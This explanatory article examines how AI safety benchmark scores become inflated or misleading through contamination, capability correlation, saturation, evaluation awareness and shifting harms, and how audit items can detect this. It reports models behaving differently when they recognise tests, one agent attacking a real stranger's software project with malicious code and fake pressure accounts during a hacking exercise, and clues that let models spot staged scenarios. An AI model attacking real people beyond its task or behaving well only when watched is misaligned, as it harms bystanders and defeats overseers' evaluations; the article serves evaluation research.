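If one chatbot refused 90% of a benchmark's dangerous requests in 2023 and another refuses 90% of them now, the newer one could be much less safe. It may have seen the requests during training, or recognized that it was taking a test. It may also be more capable, so the requests it does answer lead to more harm. Criminals may have found uses for chatbots that nobody had thought of when the benchmark maker wrote the requests. And if every leading model now scores about 90%, customers can't use the score to choose between them.

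The right check depends on why the score's meaning changed. For example, new test items can reveal that a model has memorized the old ones, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may also recognize the new items as a test.

### When the items have been public for years

TruthfulQA, published in 2021, has 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. One question might be what happens to people who crack their knuckles. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether models scored higher on such questions because the questions were public.

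For a fair comparison, Haimes and colleagues needed questions of the same kind and difficulty as TruthfulQA's that no developer had seen. Researchers sometimes keep part of a dataset private for this purpose and call it a holdout. TruthfulQA had none, so the team wrote one later, which they call a retro-holdout. They based the new questions on randomly chosen originals and wrote them without language models. They also used software to identify words that distinguished the new questions from the originals, so they could revise them.

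The new set imitates only some of the questions in one TruthfulQA category, Misconceptions. TruthfulQA filtered the rest by discarding any question that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. Haimes and colleagues could not repeat the filtering because that version is no longer available.

They then ran four tests for differences between the old and new questions.

| What they checked | How they checked it | Result |
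|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models trained before TruthfulQA came out answered both sets | Scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, within the margin of error |
| Meaning | Software turned each question into numbers and compared how similar the questions were to one another | No significant difference |
| Whether a model can tell the sets apart | They trained a small language model, BERT, to sort old questions from new | 53.7% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
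| Whether people can tell the sets apart | People saw two old questions and one new one, and picked the new one | 31.3% correct, where guessing gives 33.3% |

After the new questions passed all four tests, twenty models answered them, and some scored as much as 16 percentage points lower than on the original questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the two sets of questions are equally hard. For one of the three older models, the margin of error on difficulty was 8 points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The older models were also much weaker than GPT-4, and two sets that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one. But the difference in difficulty would have to be large to fully explain gaps of 11 to 16 points, so the publication of the questions probably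 explains a good part of them.

The gap includes more than memorization. A model would also do better on the old questions than on the new ones if its developer had used TruthfulQA to choose between checkpoints. Another study tested whether models could reconstruct a hidden wrong answer from TruthfulQA, where an exact match suggested that the model had seen the item. Mistral 7B did this most often (15% of the time) and GPT-3.5 least often (10%), the reverse of their order on score inflation. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but evidence that a model has seen a benchmark doesn't measure how many points it gained.

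A similar comparison for mathematics found that scores were up to 13% lower on newly written school problems. Haimes and colleagues could distinguish those problems from the originals using their tests, so some of the drop may have come from differences between the questions.

These results cover only part of one category of one benchmark, and only models from 2024 or earlier. Researchers cannot simply run the same questions on today's models, because parts of the new set have been online since January 2024. Like the original benchmark, a retro-holdout becomes less reliable once models can train on its questions.

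A more recent case of exposure had a much smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes came across leaked answers while searching the web during BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic later found 11 such cases that it had missed in one version of the test. With the leaks blocked, the model still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. BrowseComp measures capability, so we can't use this result to estimate how much exposure inflates safety scores today.

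### When models become more capable

A model's safety score can rise because the model has become better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model *i* is

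capabilityᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where zᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

For each safety benchmark, the researchers compared how the models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on capability. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

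| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, items with a clear answer | Gives that answer regardless of stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
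| Jailbreaks written by people | Resists them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous items | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. TruthfulQA therefore ranked models much as another capability test would. A developer could probably have raised its score by training a larger model, without working on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

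A negative correlation has the opposite implication. More capable models were generally more sycophantic, so if a developer's new model is more capable than its last one but has the same sycophancy score, the developer may have worked hard to prevent an increase in sycophancy.

Some scores mix safety and capability by construction. The Brier score is meant to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It averages the same squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used in their training experiment, so lower is better. If a model is right in a share *a* of the answers it gives with confidence *c*, its Brier score is the average of

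(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the term (a − c)², the squared gap between accuracy and confidence, measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an old model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while a new one always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. That term is zero for both, but the old model's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the new one's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

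A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be valid. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions because it knows more, which leaves its users better informed. But the correlation undermines the claim that the developer deserves credit for safety work. Ren and colleagues say that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and closely tracks capability, the property will probably improve as models do, and researchers should spend their time on something else.

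The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. The sample included a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters alongside much larger systems. Across a range that wide, differences in ability will largely determine the scores on many kinds of test. Among five models of similar ability, differences on TruthfulQA could still reflect how the developers trained them. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores wouldn't correlate with anything.

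To check whether a model's safety score rose because the model is more capable, researchers can compare it with the scores of other equally capable models. Suppose a developer's TruthfulQA score rises from 70% to 85%, but models as capable as the new one typically score 84%. Almost all of the gain would then be expected from capability alone.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published in September 2026, extends this work to 53 models, 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the relationship was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

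The study also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Two refusal benchmarks might rank the same models quite differently, so a developer that reported one in 2024 and the other in 2026 would not be measuring progress on the same scale. The disagreement may mean only that "refusal" covers several qualities. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. A benchmark maker that replaces a fixed answer key with an AI grader could therefore change what the scores mean without changing any questions.

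### When every model scores near the top

A benchmark is saturated when the models people want to compare score so close together that it no longer separates them. On XSTest, for example, three of the six models Jordan tested each refused just one of the 250 safe questions, although they differed clearly on the harder OR-Bench prompts.

A model that refuses one of 250 questions could have a true refusal rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2% on questions of that kind. Chance could easily produce the difference between that model and one that refuses four. XSTest still supports the claim that all of these models handle simple questions well, but using it to pick the best one would be close to choosing at random.

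A benchmark may still separate weak models from strong ones long after it has stopped separating the best models from each other, so whether it is saturated depends on which models are being compared. The 2026 study of 56 benchmarks covered models that varied widely in size and ability. It counted a benchmark as saturated if the best model scored less than 0.05 above the median model on a normalized scale, and dropped only four for this reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that another study measured how tightly the top models clustered on 60 popular benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

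A benchmark's age is a poor guide to whether it is saturated. In the study of 60 benchmarks, 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, but so were 42.9% of those less than two years old. A better check is whether the leading models' scores differ by more than chance would produce.

### When models recognize the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can change a score even if nobody has seen the items before. If a model recognizes a share *a* of test scenarios, its measured rate of misbehavior is

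a × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 20% of scenarios it doesn't recognize as tests. If it recognizes 10% of tests, its measured rate is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. If its successor recognizes 60%, the measured rate falls to 0.4 × 20% = 8%, although the successor is just as likely to misbehave with a real user who gives it no reason to suspect a test.

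Training on imitation honeypots could teach a model to recognize honeypots. Staged scenarios tend to share clues, such as a secret that turns up at a convenient moment or a boss nobody can reach. If every training example contains such clues and rewards good behavior, a model that behaves well only when it sees them will do as well in training as one that always behaves well.

A model that learned the narrower lesson is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental awareness, in which a model has overfitted to features of its tests, from strategic awareness, in which it chooses its behavior according to whether it is being evaluated. Someone who sees only the model's behavior in the test cannot tell the two apart.

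Developers' own reports describe awareness in many recent models:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.5** recognized many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests of some kind, according to a passage from its system card quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, notes that this awareness grew during the later stages of training, along with internal activity related to evaluations.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** mentioned being tested so often in the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios that Anthropic chose not to publish its full results. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations.
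- **Claude Mythos Preview** considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts without saying so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.
- **Claude Opus 4.8** said that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, adds that one automated audit pointed the other way, but that Anthropic seemed confident the audit was wrong.

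Models may also learn to recognize tests from sources other than test-like training data. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their own situation as reinforcement learning went on, even though that training was aimed at capabilities. It is unclear whether any developer has removed test-like data to make tests harder to recognize. Anthropic adopted newer methods with Opus 4.5, but the methods' better results outside the tests would have been enough reason to do so.

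Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often once researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. When Anthropic suppressed similar signals in Mythos Preview, the model became more willing to help with misuse but not much more deceptive, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Even then, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

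Some testers already consider models' awareness of being tested a serious enough problem to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not see either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had affected the result.

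### The replay of a real attack

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had internet access and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the owner into accepting it.

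Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet. They stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and edited the summary it used to remember its work. The edits added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

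With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run when left to continue. When the summary also told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A benchmark that only tested whether models said such an attack was acceptable would have missed the danger.

Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked even when they said, asked separately, that it would do real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports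 that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by arguing, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. A model may attack more readily if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, or hold back if it thinks someone is judging its character. Testers therefore can't correct a score just by assuming that the true rate of misbehavior is higher.

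To estimate how aware a model is of being tested, testers can count how often it mentions a test unprompted, and separately ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes doing this with records of AISI staff's own work with a coding agent. Counting misses suspicions the model doesn't express, and asking reveals what the model can recognize rather than what it notices on its own. Some awareness may be unavoidable, because a model may reasonably doubt that anyone would give it a real task with stakes as high as the test's.

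### When the harm itself changes

A benchmark can keep measuring the same thing accurately while that thing becomes a smaller part of safety. Most refusal items suit a chatbot that answers questions and do not test whether an agent working alone for hours will attack a stranger's software project. After the July incident, UK AISI built simulated exercises to test for such attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A score from an older refusal benchmark would not have covered this danger, even if the benchmark maker had kept the items secret.

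A benchmark gives each risk a fixed weight, while how much each risk matters to the people relying on the score changes over time. Attacks by AI agents mattered little to a customer choosing a chatbot in 2023, so a benchmark could omit them without misleading anyone, but they matter a great deal to a company that now gives an agent access to its computers.

An old danger can also become more serious as models become more capable. Suppose a model answers 5% of requests for help with a biological weapon, but only 2% of those answers would be useful to an attacker. The model then gives useful help in response to 0.1% of requests. If a later model also answers 5% but 40% of its answers would be useful, the figure is 2%, which is twenty times as high with the same refusal rate. These numbers are invented, but the WMDP results suggest a similar trend, since more capable models scored much higher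 on questions about subjects relevant to weapons.

Statistical tests on the benchmark's scores will not detect this kind of change, because the scores may be accurate. Someone has to compare the items with incident reports, with what users now ask for and with what experts think a model could do, and check whether the original pass mark still makes sense.

### Level and order

As with the GRE, inflation can make scores misleading but leave the ranking intact, as long as it affects every model about equally. The scores could then still help a customer find the safest of three chatbots, but they could mislead a regulator that requires a refusal rate of 85%.

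| Developer | Real refusal rate | Score if all three gain 10 points | Score if they prepare unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| B | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 80% | 84% |

With equal inflation, the customer still correctly chooses A, but A and B both meet the regulator's requirement even though neither actually refuses 85% of dangerous requests. In the last column, the scores of A, B and C are too high by 2, 5 and 14 points, and C, the least safe model, ranks first. The gap between two scores is the real gap plus the difference in inflation, so A's measured lead over C is 10 + (2 − 14) = −2 points. The order flips whenever the worse model's extra inflation is larger than the better model's real lead.

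Models' scores can fall without much change in their ranking. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* gives an example from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what is in a photograph. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The new photographs were harder, so the fall doesn't measure score inflation. Koyejo also warns that the result doesn't cover cases in which some developers train toward a test much more than others do.

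The TruthfulQA results suggest that some models' scores are inflated more than others. The estimated inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. If those estimates are right, GPT-3.5 would have scored 4.6 points higher on the public questions even if the two models were equally good at avoiding misconceptions. That difference is enough to change the order of models with close scores, but not of models 20 points apart.

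Saturation and evaluation awareness can also change how models rank. When scores are near the top of the scale, chance determines which model ranks first. And if one model recognizes most of its tests while another recognizes few, a comparison of their misbehavior rates may mainly reflect which is better at recognizing tests.

Comparisons between years are especially unreliable because an older model has usually had less exposure to a benchmark than a newer one. Suppose a model that finished training before the benchmark came out scored 60%, with no inflation. Three years later, its successor scores 74%, but 12 of those points are inflation. The developer could report a 14-point improvement when the real one is two points. The ranking of that year's models might still be correct if inflation added about 12 points to every score.

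According to Koyejo, the harm from a mistake depends on who relies on the score. A developer that uses a benchmark to guide its own work can tolerate a rough signal, since a mistake usually wastes a training run. When a regulator or customer relies on an inflated score to decide that a model is safe enough to use, the people harmed may have had no part in the decision.

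## How can benchmark makers detect and limit score inflation?

A benchmark maker can check for score inflation by mixing in items that developers haven't prepared for and seeing whether scores on those items rise as much as scores on the rest. Koretz and Béguin proposed this for school tests and called such a test a self-monitoring assessment.

Separate audit tests like NAEP have practical drawbacks. There may be no such test for the right grade or year, the scores are usually on a different scale, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Lack of effort isn't a problem with AI models, but two safety benchmarks with the same label can rank different models first, so an outside benchmark may be a poor check too.

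### What to put in an audit item

Content audit items cover material that matters to the conclusion drawn from the scores but that the main items omit. Style audit items cover the same material as the main items but change incidental features. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) give an example of a style audit item. If every main item on the Pythagorean theorem has a whole-number answer, the audit item could have an answer that isn't a whole number and let pupils use a calculator. Pupils who had only memorized the 3:4:5 ratio would probably get it wrong.

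Suppose a safety benchmark consists of blunt, one-sentence requests in English for help with explosives. A style audit item could spread the same request over six messages or put it in Portuguese. If the maker wants the score to represent weapons in general, a content audit item could ask for help with a nerve agent.

Koretz and Béguin cite a study of the GRE in which mathematics questions were generally easier when they shared both content and style with other questions than when they shared only content, and hardest when they shared only style. They suggest that a focus on style may have distracted people from the content. They don't develop this idea, but it could be useful for safety benchmarks. A harmless request that looks like the benchmark's dangerous ones would catch a model that had learned to refuse anything that looks that way. Over-refusal benchmarks such as *XSTest* work like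 this.

A benchmark maker has to decide what the score is supposed to show before writing any audit items. Koretz and Béguin describe a panel that considered how to use NAEP to check state tests. The panel decided that any growth on NAEP, however small, should be enough to "confirm" growth on a state test, partly because the two tests had different formats. Koretz and Béguin object that format usually has nothing to do with what people want to know about a pupil, so a gain that disappears in another format is a reason for doubt. A developer could also blame the format when its model fails to refuse a harmful request spread over six messages. The same objection would apply unless the developer had only ever claimed that the model refuses one-sentence requests.

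The maker then looks for patterns a developer could exploit. Koretz and Béguin recommend comparing several years' tests, reading the scoring guides, and studying test-preparation books, which show the patterns teachers already know. For a safety benchmark, the equivalents would be the templates behind the items, the grader's instructions, and any public training data written to resemble the benchmark.

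### When to add audit items

Audit items are most informative if the maker knows how hard they were before anyone prepared for the test, but nobody knows then how people will prepare. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that handle this problem differently.

| When the maker adds audit items | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, reusing the same ones | Shows how hard they are before any preparation | They may miss the patterns teachers later exploit, and teachers may come to know them |
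| At the start, in several sets that take turns | Also makes the audit items harder to predict | Requires more items |
| After a few years | The maker can target the preparation that teachers really do | Nobody knows what the results would have been without preparation |
| Some at the start and some later | The early items help calibrate the later ones | Takes up more of the test |
| Later, with a trial on pupils elsewhere who face no stakes | Supplies the missing baseline | Expensive, and those pupils may have learned a different curriculum or not try |

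The last design is much easier to use with AI. Models that finished training before a benchmark appeared can serve as the comparison group in place of the pupils elsewhere, as they did when Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions for TruthfulQA. The comparison is informative only if the older models are good enough at the task.

A benchmark maker without any baseline can still compare developers. Koretz and Barron compared schools on Kentucky's test, which reused some questions. If preparation had inflated the scores, schools with the fastest gains should have done especially well on the reused questions. Those schools had a modest advantage on them in three of four mathematics comparisons, but none in reading. Koretz and Béguin think the method probably missed some inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones and preparation may have helped with both.

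### Trials in New York

New York State was a good place to test the idea because its mathematics scores had risen much faster than its NAEP scores. State officials publicly called the results misleading and agreed to support research on the problem.

Koretz and colleagues ran three trials with mathematics tests for the fourth, seventh and eighth grades. In the first, they put six audit items into each form of a test that the state was using to try out new questions. In the second, they put up to four into each form of the real test. The third used questions that the state itself had added on parts of its curriculum it had never tested before. The researchers adapted most of their own audit items from public tests such as NAEP.

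The researchers had no results from before the inflation began, so pupils might have done worse on the audit items because those items were harder. They therefore examined which pupils had the largest gaps between their scores on ordinary and audit items. Teachers have most to gain from coaching pupils who scored just below "proficient" the year before, so those pupils should have larger gaps if the method works.

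In the fourth grade, the gap was significantly larger for these pupils in all seven usable samples. In the trial with the most data, it was also larger for poor pupils, though the effect was only about a third as big.

Results in the other grades were weaker. Most seventh-grade audit items were about as easy as the ordinary ones, so they probably weren't working as audits. The researchers had deliberately changed little to avoid making the questions harder for unrelated reasons, and may have changed too little. In one grade of the third trial, the state seemed to have made the whole test less predictable, which left less difference for audit items to reveal.

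The trials show that audit items can detect inflation, but they were not designed to measure its size. Their worst statistical problem was that each pupil answered few audit items, which a benchmark maker can avoid by giving a model hundreds. The disappointing audit items are a better guide to what could go wrong with safety benchmarks, because a maker who changes only a few words in an item could wrongly conclude that a score is sound.

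Other researchers questioned the approach when Koretz and Béguin proposed it. *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010) raised computerized adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. To stay secure, such a test needs a large and varied pool of questions. Variety would make coaching harder, but if all the questions were in the same style, preparing for that style would still raise scores, even with a pool of 10,000.

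Derek Briggs's *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items* (2010) argues for experiments as the alternative to audit items. A developer can run an experiment that a school can't, by training two copies of the same model, one with the data it added in response to a benchmark and one without. If the first copy does better on the benchmark but no better on unfamiliar requests, the extra data inflated the score. Only developers can easily run this experiment on their best models, so outsiders still need audit items.

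### Estimating inflation in a safety benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 800 familiar items, in a style developers know, and 200 audit items. A developer's old model and its new one get these results:

| Items | Old model passes | New model passes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 familiar items | 70% | 92% | 22 points |
| 200 audit items | 68% | 78% | 10 points |

The estimated inflation is the difference between the two gains:

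(92 − 70) − (78 − 68) = 12 points

Subtracting the gains corrects for the difficulty of the audit items, since the old model already scored 2 points lower on them. Comparing only the new model's two pass rates would include those 2 points and give 92 − 78 = 14 points.

Each pass rate also contains some chance error. If the maker draws new items independently for each model, the variance of a pass rate *p* on *n* items is *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. The variances of the four pass rates add up, so the standard error is

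√(0.70 × 0.30 / 800 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 800 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points. There is probably some inflation, but it could be slight or could account for almost the whole gain.

About 85% of the variance comes from the 200 audit items. If the maker used 500 items of each kind, the standard error would fall to 3.7 points with the same total number of items. To reduce it to 2.5 points while keeping 800 familiar items, the maker would need about 1,440 audit items.

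Giving both models the same items is usually more efficient, because some items are easy or hard for both. Suppose 12% of the audit items change from fail to pass and 2% change from pass to fail. The figures for familiar items are 24% and 2%. The gains are the same as before, but the standard error is 3.0 points. But the developer may have seen the audit items when the maker tested the old model.

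These calculations treat every item as separate evidence. If the maker produced 200 items from 20 templates, a model that learns one template may pass ten items at once, so the true uncertainty could be much larger than calculated.

### What can bias the estimate

The estimate of inflation is too low if preparation also helps with the audit items. For example, if 4 of the 10 points gained on those items came from training on the benchmark's format, the real improvement would be 6 points and the inflation 16. An underestimate is likely if the audit items resemble the others, as they did in some of the New York trials.

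The inflation estimate can be too high if the maker writes new audit items for the second model and accidentally makes them harder. If the added difficulty lowers the second model's score by 5 points, its gain on equally hard items would have been 15 points, so the inflation would be 7 points.

A large difference in difficulty between the audit items and the original items can also mislead, even if it stays constant. Suppose better training halves a model's failure rate on everything. The pass rate might rise from 70% to 85% on the original items, a gain of 15 points, and from 40% to 70% on the audit items, a gain of 30. The formula would then give −15 points of inflation, although there is none. This would hardly matter in the main example, where the pass rates began at 70% and 68%.

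Content and style audit items should have separate results. The 200 audit items might consist of 100 of each kind:

| Audit items | Old model passes | New model passes | Gap from the 22-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 style items | 68% | 86% | 4 points |
| 100 content items | 68% | 70% | 20 points |

Together they produce the same 12 points, but in this case the model has improved almost only at refusing the kinds of request the benchmark covers, whatever their style. The score would be nearly right as a measure of how well the model refuses those requests, but misleading as a measure of general safety. With only 100 items of each kind, the standard errors are between 6 and 7 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance.

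Audit items won't reveal every reason to distrust a score. If a model recognizes both familiar and audit items as tests and behaves well on them, its gains on the two sets will match. The formula will then show no inflation, even if the model behaves worse with real users.

### Hidden items, replacement and other remedies

Audit items mainly detect inflation. A benchmark maker can also try to limit it, though each way of doing so has a cost.

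| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the items | Training on the exact items | Outsiders can't check them, and developers can still train on the style |
| Replacing items regularly | Leaks and memorization | Scores from different years are harder to compare |
| Independent administration | Favorable test settings and selective reporting | Expensive, and depends on access to the model |
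| Releasing results for each item | Finding faulty items and suspicious gains | Can expose hidden items if the release includes their text |
| Setting retirement rules in advance | Continued use of a score that has lost its meaning | Ends a long series of results |

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, hides some of the prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark it released in December 2024 that covers 12 kinds of hazard. The first version had about 12,000 practice prompts that developers could use to prepare and another 12,000 that MLCommons kept private for official tests.

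A model that scored much higher on the practice prompts than on the private ones would probably have memorized some of the practice prompts. But comparing two sets written to the same specification can't reveal training on their shared style, just as the parallel form in the 1991 school study didn't reveal the score inflation there. MLCommons would need audit items in other styles to detect that kind of training.

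Hiding items also means that outsiders have to trust that the items are sound. If a grader marks polite refusals as failures, or an item has no clear right answer, the developer that lost points may never find out why. The benchmark maker could let a few independent reviewers read the items, and publish each set once it is out of use. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the set before testing, so that anyone could later check that nobody had changed the items.

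If the tester has to send items to the developer's own servers, the developer can see them. The tester can ask the developer to agree not to store the prompts or train on them, and the European code already restricts training on some outside evaluators' tests. Such agreements are hard to check, so it is safer to assume that a developer has seen any item its model has answered, and to keep some items in reserve.

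Regularly replacing benchmark items limits the damage from leaks, but scores can still be inflated if the maker uses old items to judge how hard the new ones are. Koretz and Béguin describe this problem in school testing, where test makers often use repeated questions to work out whether this year's test is harder than last year's. Suppose a model passes 90% of a benchmark's old items because it has seen them, and 80% of the new ones, which are just as hard. A maker that relies on the old items will conclude that the new ones are 10 points harder and raise the new score to 90%, inflating it even though nobody had seen the new items.

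The maker can avoid this by giving last year's model the new items too. If the old model passes 74% and the new one 80%, the new model scores 6 points higher on the same items, whatever their difficulty. Developers would have to keep old models available for testing. Writing and checking new items is also expensive, and few makers will do it every year if they can't tell whether anyone uses their benchmark.

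Making every item unpredictable would remove the need for separate audit items. Koretz and Béguin think this is impractical for schools, because it takes too much writing and makes scores too hard to compare from year to year. Language models have made items easier to write, but someone still has to check that they are realistic and test the right thing.

Independent administration addresses problems that better test items can't fix. A developer that runs a benchmark itself can try several settings and report the best result, while an outside tester can fix the settings in advance and publish every result. For schools, Koretz and Béguin think auditing needs either a change in policy or a third party with no stake in the scores, because everyone inside the system wants larger gains and audit items can only lower the reported gains or leave them unchanged. A safety tester that depends on developers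 for money or access has a stake in the scores.

Results for each item help outsiders see where a gain came from. If a model's pass rate rose by 15 points and nearly all of the gain came from items that share one template, coaching is a likely explanation. The maker could publish these results without revealing hidden items by listing a code for each item, along with its category, its style, whether it is an audit item, and every model's result.

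A maker also needs to decide when to retire its benchmark. It should set the rule before the scores come in, because it may be reluctant to retire a benchmark that has made it well known. It could stop ranking models once the benchmark is saturated. If two models each pass about 95% of 1,000 items, chance alone will often separate them by up to 2 points, so the rankings could end once the best five models are closer together than that. The maker could also withdraw the score if inflation measured with audit items exceeds 10 points two years in a row. A retired benchmark can still serve as a basic check that a new model hasn't become much worse.

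### One test for incentives and another for progress

An article in American Educator (2010) points out that policymakers use school tests for many purposes, although designers seldom build a test for more than one. The economist Derek Neal argues that two of these purposes conflict, tracking students' progress and judging teachers or schools. A test that tracks progress has to stay much the same from year to year, so teachers can easily coach students for it if their pay or their school's reputation depends on the results. Neal therefore proposes a separate test for each purpose.

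The test for incentives would change its questions and formats every year, so that teachers could prepare pupils for it only by teaching the subject. It wouldn't need a constant scale, because officials could reward schools or teachers for how their pupils rank against similar pupils in the same year. The test for measuring progress would keep its familiar questions and scale, but no one who could coach pupils for it would gain or lose anything from the results.

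Suppose three developers' models pass 81%, 76% and 70% of the items on a safety benchmark's incentive test one year, and 74%, 75% and 61% on the next year's test. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the first developer's model has become less safe or the test has become harder. But the second developer has overtaken the first, and customers can reward it for that.

A regulator would find ranks less useful, since the best of three dangerous models is still dangerous. It could use the incentive test to decide which developers need closer inspection, and a separate, private test to estimate whether models in general are getting safer. To keep the stakes of the private test low, it might publish only an industry average, as NAEP does not report results for individual schools. This is harder with five developers than with thousands of schools. The regulator would also have to act on any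 serious danger the private test revealed, even if that spoiled the measurement.

A developer could apply Neal's argument internally. The safety team would use one set of tests to find weaknesses and guide training, and a different team would keep another set for deciding whether to release the model. Repeated attempts would weaken this separation, because a safety team that learns its release test score after every checkpoint can choose the checkpoint that happens to do best, even if it never sees a test item. To reduce this risk, the second team could report only pass or fail, limit the number of attempts, and replace some items after each one.

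Schools have little experience with tests designed to resist score inflation. Koretz said in 2020 that attempts to redesign tests this way, including Neal's work and his own, had inspired little further research and hadn't affected practice.

### What to record from the start

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary advice for people who run benchmarks. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results, including their uncertainty. These practices would make an audit easier, because comparing results between years requires knowing exactly what the tester did the first time. An audit also requires the tester to plan a second round and reserve items for it.

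Suppose a benchmark maker is about to launch a public tracker that measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

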